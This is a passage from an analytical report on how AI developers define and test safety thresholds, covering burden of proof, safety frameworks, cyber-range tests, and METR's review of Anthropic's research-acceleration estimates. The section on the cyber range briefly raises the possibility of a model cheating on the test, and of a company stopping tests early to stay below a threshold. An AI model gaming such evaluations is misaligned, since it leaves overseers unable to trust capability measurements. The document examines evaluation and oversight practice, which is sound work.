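This rule treats all false verdicts as equally bad, although a model that is 6 points worse than R does much less damage than one that is 15 points worse. A buyer who knows what failures cost can decide better by weighing that cost against the savings from a lower price. At the measured shortfall of 4 points, N's extra failures cost $1.60 per task and its lower price saves $2, so switching would save the company about $0.40 per task on average. At the bad end of the interval, the company would lose about $2 per task.

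More testing could prevent that loss, but it isn't always worth the price. Given the company's current uncertainty, even a perfect test would be worth only about $0.30 per task on average, because switching already looks like the better choice. Over 10,000 tasks that comes to $3,000, and preparing and grading another 365 tasks could easily cost more. The company could reasonably switch to N now, monitor N's failure rate, and switch back if necessary.

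The company still shouldn't say that N has reached R's level. Other buyers would rely on that statement without knowing the company's costs, and a failure would cost some far more than $40. A vendor who advertises the tier should have to meet the stricter standard.

When the tier is a dangerous ability, a false "no" is usually the more harmful error, so the burden of proof should be reversed. The developer would have to show that the whole interval lies *below* the threshold, and an undecided result would count as "reached". This would stop developers from avoiding safeguards by running a test too small to detect the ability.

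## Deciding whether a model has crossed a company's safety threshold

That rule works only if the developer has stated the threshold precisely enough to test. Each developer sets its own thresholds in a document usually called a safety framework, which also describes the safeguards that apply once a model crosses them. The wording can have legal consequences, because California's SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

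### How three companies word their thresholds

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the cybersecurity thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in these versions:

| Framework | Cybersecurity threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
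| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | The model can attack many of the best-defended real-world systems without human help |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None |

Anthropic's previous policy described the ability to automate sophisticated, destructive attacks as a possible serious risk, but put off setting an exact threshold. The February version dropped the category without setting one. Anthropic still tests for these skills. A newer version of its policy took effect in July 2026.

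OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes the harm that follows. The same model can therefore cross one and not the other. Anterola and colleagues calculate the harm from each kind of attack as

expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million, for a total of $100 million. A new model on general sale raises the number of attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 2%, which adds $140 million in harm. If selling the model only to vetted organisations prevents 90% of that added harm, $14 million remains. If the threshold is $100 million in added harm, the model crosses it when on general sale but not when sold only to vetted organisations. A threshold based on the model's ability would give the same result in both cases.

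People care about the outcome, but it is much harder to measure. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for the worldwide cost of cybercrime, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their figures for how a model changes each kind of attack are illustrative assumptions. They found too little evidence on biological weapons to propose any number. They had more success with AI that automates AI research, where a threshold based on the speed of AI progress would cover all three companies' wording.

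Vague wording is common across the industry. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so better wording was already possible. The scores cover what the companies had written by 2025, which may differ from what they do.

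### Three ways to assess a model

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three kinds of assessment that developers use to check whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. They differ in cost and in what they can establish.

The method that takes the least work is to compare the new model with earlier ones on benchmarks. A developer can clear a model that scores consistently lower than one it has already judged safe without safeguards. It can also clear a model about as capable as one that safeguards have made safe, if it applies similar safeguards. Statistically, this is a reversed non-inferiority test, in which the developer must show that the new model is not *better* than the old one by more than a margin. The method suits models well behind the frontier. It can't clear a company's most capable model to date unless existing safeguards are enough, and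 it can miss a gain in one narrow, dangerous skill.

A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model removes a particular obstacle. If experts think novices fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, the developer tests whether the model gives novices those skills. Testing one step can be enough because every step has to succeed. If a model raises the chance of success to 90% on three steps of a four-step attack but leaves the fourth at 1%, the whole attack succeeds only 0.7% of the time.

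That reasoning fails if attackers can get around the obstacle. If they could also complete the fourth step by another route that works 30% of the time, the whole attack would succeed about 22% of the time. The assessment's accuracy therefore depends on how well the experts have identified the obstacles and the alternatives.

In a threat simulation, which doesn't depend on such a list, people carry out a safe imitation of a large part of the attack, some with the model and some without, and evaluators measure the difference in how often they succeed. This is the most direct evidence, but also the slowest and most expensive to collect. A developer is supposed to start with the comparison and move on to the more demanding assessments only if the comparison can't show that the model is below the threshold, but developers often run several assessments at once.

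### Who has to prove what

A framework can require safeguards once someone has shown that a model has crossed the threshold, or require them until someone has shown that it has not. When the evidence is inconclusive, only the second rule requires safeguards.

Proving that a model has an ability is usually easier than proving that it doesn't, because one genuine success is enough, while failures may only reflect weak elicitation. Similarly, the laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant benefit from using a model, but it may have missed a benefit large enough to matter.

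When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached "High" in cybersecurity. But it couldn't rule this out, so it treated the model as "High" and applied the safeguards for that level.

This caution makes the label less informative. A buyer or forecaster who reads that a model is "treated as High" learns only that the developer's tests could not rule out the ability. The problem grows as tests saturate. A developer that keeps using saturated tests will have to treat every new model as "High" or find other evidence, as Anthropic had to do for automated research.

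### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its threshold was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely. The model did so well on the company's task-based tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule this out. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the threshold, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought better tools could make the model a replacement for such a researcher within three months.

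The respondents knew the job and used the model, so their opinion is some evidence. But they worked for the company whose product they were judging, and they probably shared many of the same impressions. METR found that the case Anthropic made in that month's Risk Report did not adequately support the conclusion. It criticised the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that AI could greatly accelerate research, and so add to the risk, long before it could automate research completely.

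METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. By then METR had its own test results, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key field. So Anthropic's verdict was probably right, but its published evidence was too weak to show that.

Anthropic's policy that took effect in July includes a threshold for acceleration. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when two conditions hold. Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and it is plausible that the cause is automation by AI rather than faster growth in computing or other inputs. This is far more precise than "dramatic acceleration", but someone still has to choose how to measure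 capability and which earlier period to use for comparison.

Anthropic's next Risk Report came out on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company judged that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace, and that it was less confident than before because its task-based tests were saturating.

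Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, which METR was allowed to read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Measurements of this kind are not precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

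In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because a model should cross an early warning threshold before it becomes dangerous.

### METR's estimate of the acceleration

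METR published a second study on the same day. Its staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed company researchers about 15 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

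The main public evidence is Anthropic's AECI. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The result depends heavily on how one measures it:

| Measurement | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | About 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
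| METR's other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

The estimate of 1.7 comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The models that raised the figure most were not available to the public, so an outsider can miss a lot.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

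The choice of starting date can matter even more. *Over eight months of progress in two* describes how Anthropic analysed its own index when it released Claude Mythos Preview in April. Growth had risen by a factor of 1.86 (from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year) if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, but by a factor of 4.28 (from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year) if it began with Opus 4.6. The higher estimate rests on about two months of progress, so a single strong model could produce it.

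The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes Anthropic's threshold of two, so whether the company has crossed it depends on the burden of proof. A precautionary rule would count the threshold as crossed, but a rule that required proof of crossing would not.

More data would narrow the interval but leave some questions open. "Twice as fast" is a claim about distances on a composite scale, and those distances are less reliable than the order of the models. The estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 because they use different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

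The choice of earlier period is another source of disagreement. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If the fastest sustained rate was 20% above that average, the factor falls from 1.9 to about 1.6.

### How much of it AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

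*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates from METR's figures that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. It takes a total speedup of 1.9 and attributes 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, to AI. If the policy required AI alone to double the pace, total progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast as before. As Cotra summarizes the policy, the total pace has to double and AI has to be a plausible cause, which is easier to satisfy.

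Shortly before METR's study came out, Anthropic said in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, read the public version and thought the company had already crossed the threshold, though this was a personal opinion. The disagreement makes little practical difference, since both put the company close to the threshold.

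Reports from staff about their own productivity look far more dramatic, but they measure something else. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. In the simple model that Cotra uses, labour and computing for experiments matter equally:

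research output = √(labour × computing)

With the same amount of computing, doubling output takes four times as much labour. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress would now take roughly ten times as much labour, partly because good ideas get harder to find. A twelvefold gain in productivity is therefore compatible with a twofold gain in progress. But the polls aren't good evidence for the twofold gain, because a different balance between labour and computing would imply a different gain. People also disagree about what such reports mean. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI systems were as useful as having everyone work at four times the speed.

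### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Readers of METR's study can't resolve these questions themselves because Anthropic redacted parts of it. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could help other developers speed up. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

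The explanation is reasonable, since publishing a recipe for faster AI research could add to the risk that the threshold is meant to control. Still, outsiders can criticise the AECI figure but not the other evidence on which METR partly based its conclusion. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but outsiders can't verify it.

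METR disclosed several facts that bear on that trust. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

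### The verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2

METR had tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before finishing this study. In observations dated 23 September, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this mainly on the model's strong result on a task adapted from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and on information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research but thought it unlikely.

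This is consistent with the finding that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, because a company can develop models twice as fast while people still choose the direction and make the hard decisions. Bot Mutiny's account of the later study adds that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. "Unlikely" is weaker than "ruled out", so a company whose framework required proof of inability would still need more evidence about this model.

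### A threshold anyone can check

Anterola and colleagues propose a much simpler threshold for cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute has built a cyber range, a simulated company network on which models attempt a 32-step attack. A model crosses their threshold if it completes the whole attack even once. GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, so both have crossed it.

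One completion is enough to show that the model has crossed the threshold, as long as someone checks that it didn't cheat. Nobody needs to estimate a trend or ask staff for their opinion. A third party with access to the range can repeat the test, and the same rule can apply to every company.

A "no" is less certain, because a model that fails ten times may still have a substantial success rate. The rule must also set the number of attempts. A model that completes the range 5% of the time has a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty, so a company that wanted to stay below it could stop testing early. The rule must set the token budget for the same reason, since the best models do much better on long hacking tasks when they can use more tokens.

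The threshold is not clearly connected to harm. Every attempt on the range starts from the same point inside the network, so the result doesn't show whether a model could break in. Real companies may also have staff who notice an attack and respond. Anterola and colleagues consider the range the best public indicator of this kind of ability, but not a direct estimate of how often real attacks would succeed. The rule also treats GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview alike. Ten attempts each are too few to show that Mythos Preview is more reliable, but if it is, the difference could matter a great deal to an attacker.

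Under the proposal, people can therefore agree that GPT-5.5 crossed the line and still disagree about whether that should trigger anything. With Anthropic's research threshold, most people would agree that a doubling of progress matters, but they can't agree on whether it has happened. The cyber range has an advantage for deciding when to add safeguards, because a company can't delay the decision by disputing the measurement. It works best as a minimum that triggers closer study, while the more expensive assessments estimate the harm.

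### Do companies move the line?

Critics accuse companies of reinterpreting their thresholds as models get close to them. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Anthropic dropped its unfinished cybersecurity category in February 2026, two months before it announced Mythos Preview. It withheld that model from general sale because of its strong hacking skills, but without a cybersecurity threshold, outsiders had no written commitment to hold the company to.

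Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set a threshold that a model would reach by completing at least half of a set of tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. When the company treated a threshold of this kind as an early warning in a later report, critics objected that it had not formally changed the policy. No model had reached the threshold, so Anthropic had not broken its promise, but it had suggested that it might not act on the promise as written.

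Companies can reply that the early wordings were poor measures of risk, and some evidence supports this. METR put the 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, so the model might well have passed Anthropic's 2023 threshold, although the tasks were different. But METR also judged the risk of a catastrophe from that model automating research to be very low, so applying the old wording could have produced a false positive.

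Revisions to a threshold don't always favour the company. A model can reach the newer threshold, a doubling of progress, long before it can do a researcher's whole job. For example, METR doubts that Mythos 5.2 can fully automate research, but Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the newer threshold.

The charge is more convincing when it concerns how companies interpret close results. In August, Anthropic had private evidence that its research might already be moving more than twice as fast, but it publicly concluded "not yet". To reach that verdict, it only had to resolve an uncertain measurement in its own favour, without changing the threshold. The public might not have known how close the result was if METR hadn't had access.

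A company that finds a threshold badly worded should be free to correct it, but it should explain the change before testing the next model. It could then judge that model by the old and new wordings and publish both results. For a threshold such as "twice as fast", it should also state in advance which index it will use, which earlier period it will compare with, and what it will do if the uncertainty interval includes two.
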